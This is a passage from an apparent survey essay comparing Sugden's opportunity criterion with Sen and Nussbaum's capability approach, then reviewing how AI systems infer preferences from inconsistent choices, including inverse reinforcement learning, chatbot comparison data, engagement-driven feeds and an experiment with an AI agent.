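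Crettez reports that Sugden clarified in 2021 that the principle that more opportunity is always better applies to each person separately. For society as a whole, Sugden requires the arrangement to satisfy the strong criterion, but he does not claim that adding options always improves it. According to Crettez, the regulations that Sugden defends in his book all expand people's opportunities for mutually beneficial transactions. Such reforms avoid the problem of comparing gains with losses, but many government decisions require that comparison.

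### Can opportunity replace preference?

Fumagalli accepts that preferences are a difficult basis for welfare economics, but argues that opportunity is no better. Part of his case is that economists often need to know how much opportunity a policy provides, and have no good way to measure it. They could count options, but a shop with ten nearly identical jams doesn't offer more opportunity than a shop with jam, bread and cheese in any sense that matters to most customers. To correct for this, they need to know how different the options are, but it is hard to decide which differences matter without considering what people prefer.

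Economists could instead count only options that a person might reasonably want. Sugden considered this approach in 1998 but conceded that it seemed to require contestable ideas about which preferences are normal or reasonable. He later stopped trying to measure opportunity. He thinks economists can judge, without listing everyone's options, whether an arrangement leaves people free to make the exchanges they want. The two theorems support him because they establish this freedom for markets in general without measuring the size of anyone's opportunity set.

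Fumagalli also denies that more opportunity is always good for people. Suppose two neighbors fish in the same lake with rods, and each catches three fish a day. If both get nets, each can catch more by using one, whatever the other does. But when both use nets, the stock declines and each catches only one fish a day, even though both have more options than before.

Sugden does not claim that a society always gains when each member's options increase, though the lake example is a good objection to that idea. His theorems do not cover the example, because they assume that one person's consumption does not affect anyone else's. A contractarian could recommend a ban on nets, since both neighbors could agree to it. To predict their agreement, however, she has to assume that both prefer more fish to fewer. This is an assumption about their preferences, though it is as uncontroversial as Sugden's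 assumption that people want more money.

Opportunity can therefore replace preference in the general argument for competitive markets, but it is much less useful for choosing between particular policies. If a town can afford either a swimming pool or a library, the opportunity criterion does not rank them, because neither gives residents everything the other would. An economist who relies on preferences could ask residents how much they would pay for each, though their answers, like the prices students put on their mugs, might depend on how she asks.

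## Opportunity and capability compared, 2006–2026

Unlike the opportunity criterion, Sen and Nussbaum's capability approach allows judgments about which opportunities matter most, so it could help a town choose between a swimming pool and a library. Sugden thinks those judgments are a danger to liberty.

### What the two approaches share

Sen judges a person's position by the ways of living really open to her, including those she never takes up. In a 2011 passage that Jens Peter Brune quotes, Nussbaum describes a capability as an "opportunity to select". Sugden also counts options that people do not use. Neither approach requires coherent preferences, because an economist can establish that Joe could have had either cake or fruit without knowing how he ranks them.

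The two approaches also overlap in what they count as an option. Sugden's theorems cover only goods that people trade, but Dold and Lewis (2023), in *Neglected topos in behavioural normative economics*, note that his broader idea of opportunity includes ways of life, such as being married or having children. The approaches differ mainly in why an option counts. Sen defines capabilities as freedoms to achieve what a person has reason to value, while Sugden counts anything she might want, with or without a good reason.

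### Who decides what people have reason to value?

In 2006, Sugden compared Sen's account of opportunity with that of the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. He found a tension in both. Sen and Mill treat freedom as an important part of well-being, but they also hold that desires adapt to circumstances, so what people want is not always a good guide to what would be good for them. Someone who has been poor all her life may have stopped wanting things she never expected to get. But if we don't trust her desires, we need another way to decide which freedoms are valuable to her.

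Sen links a person's well-being to her freedom to choose what she has reason to desire, and he relies on democratic discussion for a shared judgment of what that is. Mill links it to her freedom to act on her own desires, whatever they are, within the limits of a fair initial distribution of resources. Sugden agrees with Mill because Sen's approach lets other people decide which of her options count.

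Suppose a town's residents discuss betting and conclude that nobody has reason to value it. If the council then closes the only betting shop, it takes away no freedom that the residents recognize as valuable. A man who enjoyed betting there has still lost something he wanted. Under Sugden's criterion, his loss counts without anyone having to decide whether betting is worthwhile.

Qizilbash (2011), in *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach*, replies that the criticism succeeds only on a narrow reading of Sen. Sen agrees that judging society by people's capabilities alone would leave too little room for liberty. In *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005), he discusses a woman, Natasha, who wants to go out one evening. If the authorities forced her to stay at home, she would lose an opportunity. If they ordered her to go out, she would be doing what she wanted anyway, but they would still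 have violated her freedom by making the decision for her. Sen calls these the opportunity and process aspects of freedom, and thinks capability covers only opportunity.

The criticism is weaker if Sen's views on liberty are taken into account. He can oppose closing the betting shop because the council is overriding a decision that belongs to the gambler, even if the residents are right about betting. Long before 2006, he had argued that one person's preference should determine the social preference on some matters.

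This reply limits what a majority may forbid, but a government also has to decide which opportunities to pay for. If the council can fund either a library or a betting shop, respect for the gambler's liberty gives it no basis for choosing between them. Somebody has to judge which opportunity is more valuable, and Sugden's criterion avoids this judgment only because it does not rank the two.

Democratic discussion may also require some prior judgments about which capabilities matter. People need education and freedom of speech to take part on equal terms, so a society that relies on discussion already treats those capabilities as valuable. Critics have argued that Sen therefore can't leave the choice of capabilities entirely to public debate.

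### Nussbaum's list

Nussbaum is more exposed to Sugden's criticism because she names the capabilities that every society should secure. Her list of ten includes bodily health, control over one's environment, and the use of the senses, imagination and thought, which she says requires an education that includes literacy. She has criticized Sen for not saying which capabilities matter most or how much of each a just society owes its citizens. She answers the first question with her list, but this means that a philosopher has proposed what other people have reason to value.

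Nussbaum replies that governments should give adults these capabilities and leave them free not to use them. Someone with enough food can still fast, and someone who can vote can stay at home on election day. In *Aspiration and the Capabilities List* (2014), she describes capabilities as allowing people to flourish in many ways, according to their own religious or secular beliefs. Qizilbash adds that she follows Mill in letting people act on whatever desires they have if they don't harm others. He thinks this partly answers the core of Sugden's criticism.

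It answers the worry that governments will force people to live in approved ways, but the list still affects which freedoms they get. Suppose a council spends £500 per resident on reading classes because literacy is on the list. A woman who would rather spend £500 on repairing her van can skip the classes, but she can't have the money. In *Opportunity as mutual advantage* (2010), Sugden also argues that measuring what is in people's opportunity sets misses the open-ended side of opportunity, which liberals should value. A list has a similar problem, since its author cannot include ways of living that nobody has thought of yet. Nussbaum treats her list as open to revision, but somebody still has to decide when to revise it.

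Officials may also ignore the distinction between having a capability and using it. Qizilbash cites Séverine Deneulin's argument that people who apply Sen's approach will need a list and will usually measure what people do. Children who attend school are easier to count than those who could attend. An official who has to raise attendance may then treat absence as a problem, even when a family has a good reason for it. Qizilbash notes that both Sen and Nussbaum recognize the danger that others will impose illiberal restrictions when applying their ideas.

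### Four standards compared

The four standards in the table give different answers to four practical questions. P* is Bernheim and Rangel's relation, which ranks one option above another if the person never chooses the second when both are available.

| Question | P* | True preferences | Opportunity | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides which options matter? | The person, through the choices an economist agrees to count | The person, as she would choose without what an economist considers errors | Nobody: anything she might want counts | For Sen, public discussion; for Nussbaum, a list that people can revise |
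| Can it rank two options? | Only if her choices between them don't conflict | Yes, if she has a true preference between them | No, it only ranks a set of options above a smaller set that it contains | Sometimes, with a judgment about which capabilities matter more |
| Does a missing ability count if the option is formally available? | Only if the economist treats the option as unavailable | Yes, but as a source of error | Only if she must be able to use an option for it to count | Yes |
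| What if she has adapted to deprivation? | Her settled choices count as they are | They count unless correcting her errors would change them | What she lacks is still missing from her set, but has no special importance | What she lacks still counts as a loss |

All of the standards require some outside judgment, which is close to Kolmar's point about methods based on behavior. Opportunity requires the least, since an economist only has to establish what a person can obtain, but this is also why it ranks so little. Capability can rank more because it allows judgments about what matters, although Sen accepts that people may not agree on enough of them to rank every pair. Nussbaum's list identifies what people should have, but it doesn't settle whether health care or schools should come first if a council can't afford adequate provision of both. The capability approach also leaves the choice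 between cake and fruit to Joe.

### A free legal service that nobody uses

Suppose a landlord wrongly keeps £600 of Rosa's deposit. A free legal service in her town could probably get it back, but applying requires completing a long written form, and she reads poorly. She has known about the service for years and never used it. Her neighbor Carl, who has also lost a deposit, reads well but has never used the service because he dislikes lawyers. An economist who looks only at who applied would record the same choice for both.

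An economist who treats applying as an option for both of them would conclude from P* that each is better off not applying. This may be right for Carl, but for Rosa it depends on what her option was. If she cannot complete the form, legal help was never an option for her, and her choices reveal nothing about whether she wants it. If she could complete it with three days of struggle, her choices show only that she would rather give up a good chance of £600 than go through that.

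Bernheim's test for misunderstandings wouldn't help, because Rosa knows what the service offers and why she can't use it. The economist could learn more by arranging for someone to take applications by phone. If Rosa then applied whenever she could, P* would rank getting help by phone above getting no help. But the economist would think of offering a phone line only if she already suspected that reading was the obstacle.

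Thaler and Sunstein would look for Rosa's true preference by asking what she would choose without her actual limitations, in which case she would read the form easily and apply. This standard counts legal help as better for her, but it also classifies her decision not to apply as inferior, although that may be the best decision available to someone who can't read the form. Thoma's objection to hypothetical preferences also applies, because a Rosa who could read anything would have no use for a phone line or a reading class, one of which the actual Rosa needs.

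Under the opportunity criterion, whether Rosa has the same opportunity as Carl depends on what it means for an option to be open. If the service only has to accept applications from everyone, she has the same opportunity. But Dold and Lewis quote Sugden's own definition of an opportunity as something a person has the power to bring about if he chooses. Rosa does not have that power, so by this definition she lacks the opportunity.

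Even so, the criterion might not require anyone to help Rosa. Sugden wants markets in which people can make any trade that others are willing to make with them. If a neighbor would complete the form for £20 and Rosa would pay it, a law that allowed only lawyers to do this work would take an opportunity from both of them. But if Rosa doesn't have £20, she can't make the trade, and the criterion doesn't require the neighbor to work for free.

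Sugden treats fair distribution as a separate matter, which he would frame in terms of real income (what people's incomes can buy). But if Rosa and Carl have the same income and face the same prices, they are equal by that measure, even though only Carl can use the service.

The capability approach handles this part of the case best. It counts what a person can do with the resources available to her, so the same free service gives Carl a capability that Rosa lacks. Carl doesn't lose that capability by refusing to use the service, because he could apply if he changed his mind. The council could help Rosa by taking applications over the phone, paying someone to complete forms, or teaching her to read. The approach does not determine which is best. Learning to read would allow her to do many other things, but it would take much longer and she might not want to go to classes.

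Adaptation makes the case harder. Suppose the council opens a phone line, and Rosa still doesn't call because she has come to believe that the law is not for people like her. P* now ranks going without help above getting it, because she can easily apply and never does. An economist looking for true preferences would ask whether accurate information about the service would change her mind. If not, he must either accept her choice or count her resignation as an error. By Sugden's criterion, she now has the opportunity and is responsible for whether she uses it.

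A capability theorist could agree that Rosa now has the capability and leave her alone, or could argue that her resignation is itself an obstacle, so that she still isn't really free to call. Nussbaum writes that the presence of capabilities in a society prevents "pessimistic adaptive preferences" and encourages people to hope. If Rosa saw other tenants get their deposits back, she might start to think she could too. But until then, treating her refusal as a sign that she is unfree comes close to overruling her.

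In *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism*, Qizilbash explains why this problem affects several theories. A theory can deal with adaptation by setting stricter conditions on the desires that count toward well-being, but stricter conditions let a government override more of a person's actual desires. This applies to theories of informed desire as well as to capability, so an economist who objects to Sen's "reason to value" cannot avoid the problem by turning to true preferences.

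### Adding psychology to opportunity

Several economists who accept much of Sugden's criticism of standard welfare economics think he neglects what people need to use their opportunities. *The limits of opportunity-only* (2021) uses the economist James Buchanan's work to argue that people need "agentic capabilities" to navigate their options, particularly when those options affect what they come to want. Dold and Lewis connect this idea to Sen's process aspect of freedom. How someone comes to want something can matter, as well as whether she can get it.

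In *Taking psychology seriously* (2025), Malte Dold, Elias van Emmerick and Mark Fabian develop the idea with self-determination theory. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan hold in this theory that people have basic needs for autonomy (a sense of acting by one's own will), competence (a sense of being good at what one does) and relatedness (a sense of being loved and belonging). Dold and his co-authors argue that opportunity alone does not give people the sense of control that Sugden's responsible agent is supposed to have.

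They are right that Rosa needs more than opportunity, and Sen would agree. But they understand agency subjectively, as a person's sense of being in control, so "agentic capability" can measure something different from Sen's capabilities, which are things that people can actually do. If Rosa's brother has always handled her letters, she may feel competent and in control of her life but be unable to apply for legal help when he is away. Carl may feel helpless in front of official forms and still complete them well.

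Sugden (2023), in *Self-realisation and usefulness*, makes a similar point about self-determination theory, which he describes as a theory of how people perceive their own self-determination. People can feel that they control an outcome when they do not, as when they use a Ouija board. But he mainly objects to the ideal of life he finds in the theory. The theory grew out of a 1971 experiment in which Deci asked students to solve puzzles in three sessions on separate days, with magazines to read as an alternative. He offered some students money for solving puzzles in the second session. In the third session, when nobody was paid, those students spent less time on the puzzles than the others.

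Deci and Ryan call an activity intrinsically motivated if people do it for its own sake, and they treat such activities as the model of self-determined behavior. Sugden objects that this makes play the ideal form of human life and work an inferior one. Deci and Ryan recognize that people can come to endorse useful tasks as their own, but still rank this below doing something purely for interest or fun. Sugden thinks they overlook the satisfaction people find in being useful to one another. A neighbor who completes Rosa's form for £20 may find the form dull and want the money, yet be glad she helped.

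This is a good reason not to judge markets by how closely work resembles play, but a weaker objection to the idea that people need certain skills before an opportunity is useful to them, because Rosa's difficulty with the form doesn't depend on any theory of motivation.

*Fundamental freedoms and optimal functioning* reports three studies, including one of 778 people in five countries and another of 495 Americans. It finds that Nussbaum's capabilities predict people's wellness, and that the satisfaction or frustration of their psychological needs helps to explain the connection. This supports Nussbaum's view that the things on her list tend to be good for people. But the studies measured capabilities with a questionnaire, and someone who has adapted to deprivation may not report everything she lacks. Capabilities also remain distinct from psychological needs, since Sen and Nussbaum would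 count a missing capability as a loss even if it had no effect on how someone felt.

### Opportunity in law

In *Opportunity, not Welfare*, Van Emmerick and Dold (2022) recommend the opportunity criterion to judges and lawmakers. Many legal scholars evaluate laws by how well they satisfy people's preferences, but laws can change those preferences. Drivers may also underestimate how badly they would feel after injuring someone, so the rule they would choose before an accident may differ from the one they would choose afterward. Van Emmerick and Dold propose judging laws instead by the options they leave people.

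They define opportunity as the options that a person can "effectively choose from", and compare the criterion with Sen's approach. The word "effectively" brings the two approaches closer together. In one of their examples, American copyright law allows people to use protected work if they transform it enough, but small producers often can't afford to defend such a use in court, while large companies can. Like Rosa, these small producers have a formal right they can't use.

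Their discussion of Amazon relies on the same idea. They cite evidence that shoppers typically consider only 10 to 15 options for a given product, and argue that Amazon's recommendations largely determine which ones. They therefore doubt that its 12 million products give people as much choice as they appear to. This concern is reasonable, but it assumes that Amazon's range overwhelms shoppers, which Sugden thinks rarely happens.

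Van Emmerick and Dold also go beyond Sugden when a law helps one side and harms the other. In 2008, the US Supreme Court limited the punitive damages Exxon had to pay for an oil spill in Alaska. They argue that larger damages would have let fishermen and tourism workers restore their livelihoods or start new ones, without reducing Exxon's opportunities, because the company would have remained viable. But a company that pays more has less to spend, so its opportunity set shrinks. We might well think that the fishermen's gain matters more than Exxon's loss, but that is a judgment about which opportunities are valuable, and Sugden meant his criterion to avoid such judgments.

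This work therefore does converge with Sen's. Once an option counts only if people can use it, and a court may weigh one person's options against another's, the opportunity criterion can guide many more decisions, but it also becomes open to the objection that Sugden made to Sen. Van Emmerick and Dold accept that some people would lose under their proposal. They hope that people would still regard the rules as fair overall, as drivers accept speed limits despite the occasional fine.

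### A return to stable preferences

Psychology has also led some economists back toward preferences. In *Agentic preferences*, Fabian and Dold (2022) ask how a planner can justify a nudge that changes what people want. They reject the proposal to ask people afterward whether they approve, because a nudge can create the approval that is supposed to justify it. For example, customers may be just as satisfied after a cafeteria switches to smaller plates, but their satisfaction doesn't show whether the old plates led them to take too much or the new ones changed how much food seems normal.

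Fabian and Dold instead look for preferences that people have formed by trying out ways of life. In their example, a woman who wants to be an astronaut joins a gymnastics club and takes a course in astrochemistry. She loves the course but keeps missing gymnastics sessions. If missing them depresses her, the goal may still suit her, and she could try swimming instead of gymnastics. If she doesn't mind, she may be better suited to research on the ground. Over time, her goals shape smaller preferences, such as choosing a salad over a burger. Fabian and Dold call preferences formed this way agentic preferences, and argue that they are stable enough for planners to identify and use.

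This is a plausible account of how some preferences become stable, and unlike earlier attempts to recover true preferences, it does not require people to reason perfectly. But it answers a different question from the one Sugden and Sen ask. A planner who relies on agentic preferences is again trying to find out what people really want, and will need a reason to trust some of their feelings over others. Joe's conflicting regrets, for example, could support either dish. Fabian and Dold accept that their theory is little help with choices such as which brand of butter to buy.

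Learning from experience can also strengthen adaptation. Rosa fails and feels ashamed each time she tries to complete a form, so she gradually settles into a life without lawyers. Her preference is now stable, and avoiding forms does make her feel better. Fabian and Dold also require agentic preferences to be reasonable, autonomous and connected with well-being, so a planner could decide that Rosa's does not qualify. But the planner would then be judging what Rosa has reason to want, which Sugden feared would happen under Sen's approach.

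## AI systems that learn from inconsistent choices, 2015–2026

Engineers who build software to act for people also have to work out what those people want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts economists, who try to recover people's objectives from data, with reinforcement learning researchers, who usually take an objective as given and look for the best way to achieve it. In reinforcement learning, the objective is a reward, a number that is higher for better outcomes. When nobody can write down a reward for what people want, engineers have the system infer one from people's choices, so they face the same problem as economists.

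### From choices to rewards

In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes what a person does, such as the route she takes through a town, and looks for a reward that would explain it. Chatbot developers more often use comparisons. People pick the better of two answers to the same question, and the developers use these picks to fit a reward model, a program that scores answers. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

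Either way, engineers need a rule that connects rewards to choices. The most common one makes a person more likely to choose an option the higher its reward. For two options x and y with rewards r(x) and r(y), the probability that she chooses x is

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(–α[r(x) – r(y)]))

where α measures how reliably she picks the better option. If α is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always takes the option with the higher reward. If α is 1, she chooses x half the time when the rewards are equal, 73 percent of the time when x is better by 1, and 88 percent when it is better by 2. Applied to comparisons, this is the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians who published it in 1952.

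The rule allows only for random mistakes, which are less likely when the difference between the options is large. Any steady influence on a person's choices that the engineers have not described therefore ends up in the reward. When Joe takes cake on 20 days out of 30 because of the display, the system ranks cake above fruit, just as the swaps index did. It gives cake a higher reward by about 0.7 and treats the 10 days of fruit as noise. If the engineers added the display to the description of each dish, the system would predict Joe perfectly, but it would do so by giving a high reward to being in front, as if Joe wanted prominence itself.

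### Building biases into the inference

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes she could quit to show that a model can predict behavior well without identifying what a person values. The paper's solution is to include particular biases in the model, so that the system can attribute some choices to a bias instead of to the person's values.

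They include false beliefs and a form of impatience called hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where a higher k means more impatience. Suppose k is 1, and Alice is walking to a vegetarian cafe that is worth 50 to her. One step before the cafe, she will pass a donut shop worth 30. When the shop is four steps away, the donut is worth 30/5, or 6, and the cafe is worth 50/6, or about 8.3, so she heads for the cafe. At the shop door, the donut is worth 30 and the cafe only 25, so she goes in. Beth has the same tastes but foresees that she would go in too. She takes a route that avoids the shop, though it is two steps longer, because the cafe is still worth 50/8, or 6.25, to her when she sets out, which is more than the donut's 6.

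To infer rewards from such routes, the system calculates how likely the observed route would be under many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and noise, and gives more weight to the combinations that make it likelier. Alice's walk would be unlikely for someone who simply wants a donut or simply wants the cafe, so the system infers either that she chooses very erratically or that she prefers the cafe and failed to foresee the temptation. Beth's detour is harder to interpret, because she may have been avoiding donuts or heading for a noodle shop on the way that she did not know was closed.

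In one test, an imaginary person went to the donut shop twice and the cafe once. A model that did not account for impatience inferred that she preferred donuts. The model of Evans and colleagues gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe, and 54 percent of 50 people who saw the same routes agreed. Both figures are close to one half, so the test mainly shows that neither the model nor the people simply counted visits. Because she was imaginary and could not be asked, the test compared the model with other people's guesses about her preferences. Evans and colleagues name finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

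The method also depends on the designers' decision in advance that the value of a meal before discounting is what the person really prefers. Economists had already found that the same choices can fit a bias toward the present or a bias toward the future, so a system that considers only present bias will attribute the choices to it.

### The same behavior with opposite rewards

A more ambitious system might learn people's biases along with their rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why it can't do this from behavior alone. They call the process that turns a person's reward into behavior her planner, and it includes all her errors. Even if the system already knew what she would do in every situation, it would still have to divide her behavior into a reward and a planner.

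For example, Norah orders an apple for next week but takes a Snickers when she can have one right away. Each row of the table explains both choices.

| Explanation | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| She prefers apples but gives in to temptation | Apple 1, Snickers 0 | Takes the better snack when ordering ahead and the worse one on the spot |
| She prefers Snickers but orders against her taste | Apple –1, Snickers 0 | Takes the worse snack when ordering ahead and the better one on the spot |
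| She doesn't care | 0 for everything | Orders apples ahead and takes Snickers on the spot, whatever the rewards |
| She is perfectly rational | 1 for doing what she does, 0 for anything else | Always takes the action with the highest reward |
| She is perfectly irrational | –1 for doing what she does, 0 for anything else | Always takes the action with the lowest reward |

The second explanation isn't absurd, since people do order healthy food that they don't enjoy. The last three are empty because they could explain any behavior. When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor, and we might expect this to rule out the silly ones.

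Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does the reverse. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce all the person's behavior, so none can be much shorter than a plain description of that behavior. The last three rows add almost nothing to such a description, so they are among the shortest possible explanations. The second row only adds minus signs in front of the first row's reward and planner, so the two are about equally long. A system that favors short programs therefore has no reason to prefer a person's real reward to its exact opposite.

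For Norah's two choices, the temptation story is about as short as the empty ones. A realistic account becomes longer than the empty ones when a program has to cover all of her behavior, because it has to describe her errors in detail. It would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate, and why it changes what she will pay for wine by less. Armstrong and Mindermann state this part of the argument as a conjecture and support it with examples. They also assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which any chosen explanation is one symbol long.

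It may still be possible to learn what Norah wants despite this result. People constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which rewards are sensible and which errors are normal, and that engineers have to give a system some of these "normative assumptions". They hope that a few will be enough. The system could start by asking Norah, but it would still have to assume that her answers are a good guide. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions.

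Later results suggest that one correct assumption may not be enough. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that the behavior of people who discount the future hyperbolically, as Alice does, generally does not reveal enough about their reward to determine which course of action would be best for them.

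Other researchers have tried to learn more realistic planners from data. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) models how people decide which of two patients should receive a kidney. Earlier interviews showed that some people consider whether a patient has dependents but ignore how many, and that some just count the features in favor of each patient. The new model learns how a person simplifies each feature, then combines the results into a choice. It predicts decisions at least as well as earlier models, and people can read its rules.

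Knowing a person's rule does not show whether the rule is a mistake. Someone who treats one dependent the same as four may be saving effort, or may believe that the number shouldn't matter. The model also assumes that the order of two options does not affect which one a person picks. This is sensible for allocating kidneys, but the model could not represent someone who chooses as Joe does unless prominence counted as a feature of the option.

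### Comparisons between chatbot answers

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if people favor answer A over B by odds of 2 to 1, and B over C by 3 to 1, they must favor A over C by 6 to 1. No set of scores can fit a group that favors A over B, B over C and C over A. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles among the ways human comparisons violate the model, along with differences between the people who make them. If half of these people like short answers and half like long ones, the totals look the same as if everyone were indifferent. The review cites a proof that detecting such a mixture of tastes requires rankings of three or more answers, rather than comparisons of two at a time.

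In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction about odds on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. The site gives each model one score. Based on how the two versions of Meta's Llama 3 did against the same other models, the larger should have beaten the smaller in 60.3 percent of votes that were not ties, but it won 64.7 percent. Across all pairs of versions of a single model, votes were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores implied, so a predicted win rate of 70 percent became 76 percent.

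The likely reason is that two versions of a model give similar answers, so voters compare them on the few details that differ. The better version then wins more reliably than it would against a very different model, where the vote depends more on taste. This is a context effect because how reliably an option wins depends on what it is compared with. Voters need not be making a mistake, but a system that uses the standard rule has to treat the effect as noise or distort the scores to fit it. Bakshi and colleagues offer only as a hypothesis that reward models have the same fault. A leaderboard scores a language model across many questions, whereas a reward model scores one answer to one question.

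They also added a third answer to the menu, with language models instead of people as judges. Under the usual extension of the rule to larger menus, a new answer should take votes from all the others in proportion to their popularity. When the choices were pooled over many questions, a near-copy instead took votes mostly from the answer it resembled. Within a single question the effect was smaller, and it was clear for only two of the four judges.

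Some comparisons may not reflect any settled preference. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) applies an earlier experiment on "choice blindness", in which researchers secretly swap the option a person chose for the one she rejected, and she often fails to notice. People who compared answers for training did not detect such swaps. Reward models trained on the unstable labels looked normal on standard measures, so engineers can't rely on those measures to reveal the problem. Missing a swap doesn't show that a person has no preference, since she may simply be inattentive or have only a weak one.

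There is less evidence on the effects of wording. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) surveyed 15 people, who rated the harmfulness of two pairs of requests. The requests in each pair were worded differently but meant the same thing. Ratings differed significantly within one pair but not the other. These results are too limited to show how common such framing effects are.

### More engagement, less benefit

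Social media companies have far more data on choices than any economist, and they mostly record engagement, such as how long people stay and what they click on. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away.

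Their model assumes a platform that only wants to benefit its users. Each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side decides whether to open the site. After each item, the user remains interested with probability q. An item also appeals to her impulsive side with probability p, and she then moves on to the next item automatically, even if she has lost interest. The three authors call p the "moreishness" of the content. If v is the average value of an item while she is interested, and W is what she could gain by spending the time elsewhere, her expected benefit from a visit is

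(v – W)/(1 – q) – pW/(1 – p)

and the expected number of items she views is

1/(1 – q) + p/(1 – p)

In both formulas, the first part covers the time until she loses interest, and the second covers the time she spends scrolling afterward. Greater moreishness lengthens her visit and reduces what she gets from it. In the table, v is 2 and W is 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
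|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| Still more moreish | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A platform that counts only items viewed would see almost no difference between the third row and the last, though the user gains 1 in one case and 20 in the other. In the fourth row, the user stays away because she foresees that a visit would leave her worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only the moreishness of its content, the level that maximizes engagement leaves the user with a benefit of exactly zero. Engagement would rise steadily as the platform approached that level, but users would quit if it went any further.

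The result depends on what else changes with moreishness. If more gripping items are also more valuable, a moderate increase can help both the platform and the user. The platform therefore needs to know which kind of content it has, and it can't learn this from session length alone.

Kleinberg and colleagues also openly assume that the reflective side's preferences are the user's actual ones. Sugden rejected the same assumption when Thaler and Sunstein made it about the traveler and the cinnamon buns. He could say that a user who scrolls for another hour is doing what she wants at each moment. The formulas would still predict her behavior, but the last column would show only her welfare as she judged it before she started.

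### An audit of Twitter's feed

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) investigated whether engagement on Twitter, now X, differed from what people said they wanted in February 2023. Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted actions such as reposting a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes.

The 806 participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. Milli and her co-authors also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all these tweets in random order and said for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If the algorithm's selection was angrier than the latest tweets, the accounts a person had chosen to follow could not be the whole explanation.

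| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with the latest tweets (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Participant wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| The same, for political tweets only | –0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Tweet is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |

A standard deviation measures how much an outcome usually varies, so the first figure is very small. Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the latest tweets, but they liked its choices of political tweets less. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so for politics at least, the tweets that kept people there were not the ones they said they wanted.

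Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets she said she most wanted, out of the roughly 20 already collected. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Some people might not endorse losing tweets from the other side as a result of their considered answers, though a platform with millions of tweets to choose from might find civil ones from that side.

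The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit captured only one point in time. The audit also doesn't show which kind of evidence to trust. A person who says she doesn't want angry political tweets may be reporting a firm judgment or describing the sort of reader she would like to be. Ferreira would give her answer special weight if it stayed the same when the setting changed, but the audit asked her only once about each tweet.

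### Showing or telling an AI agent

People can also give instructions to an AI agent, a program that makes decisions for them. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether agents learn more from such instructions or from past choices. Between February and April 2026, they recruited American adults online and analyzed the results of 267 of them. The experiment had these stages:

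1. Each person chose between 13 pairs of lotteries with money prizes.
2. She wrote instructions for an agent that would choose between similar lotteries on her behalf. She could look back at her own choices while she wrote.
3. She decided whether the agent should use her choices or her instructions.
4. She chose between 13 new pairs herself, without knowing that the researchers would compare her choices with the agent's.

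The agent was Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5. One copy received only the person's first 13 choices, and another received only her instructions. Any decision made by a copy, or by the person herself in the last stage, could determine her bonus, so she had a reason to write clear instructions and choose sincerely.

The copy given past choices matched 74 percent of the person's later decisions, and the copy given instructions matched 71 percent, a small difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The model matched 65 percent with no information about the person. Two well-selected choices were as useful as the whole set of instructions. A standard economic model fitted to the same 13 choices matched 75 percent.

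The better method also varied from person to person. Past choices worked better for 46 percent of people, instructions worked better for 28 percent, and the two did equally well for 27 percent (figures are rounded). Among people for whom the method made a difference, 56 percent picked the better one, which is not reliably better than chance.

Ellis and Huang attribute the gap mainly to the difficulty of putting preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions from the person's 13 choices, they were about six times as long as the person's own, and the match rose to 73 percent. The gap was also larger for people who made inconsistent choices of the kind Allais described. Each such inconsistency lowered the match by about four points when the agent had instructions and by less than three when it had choices.

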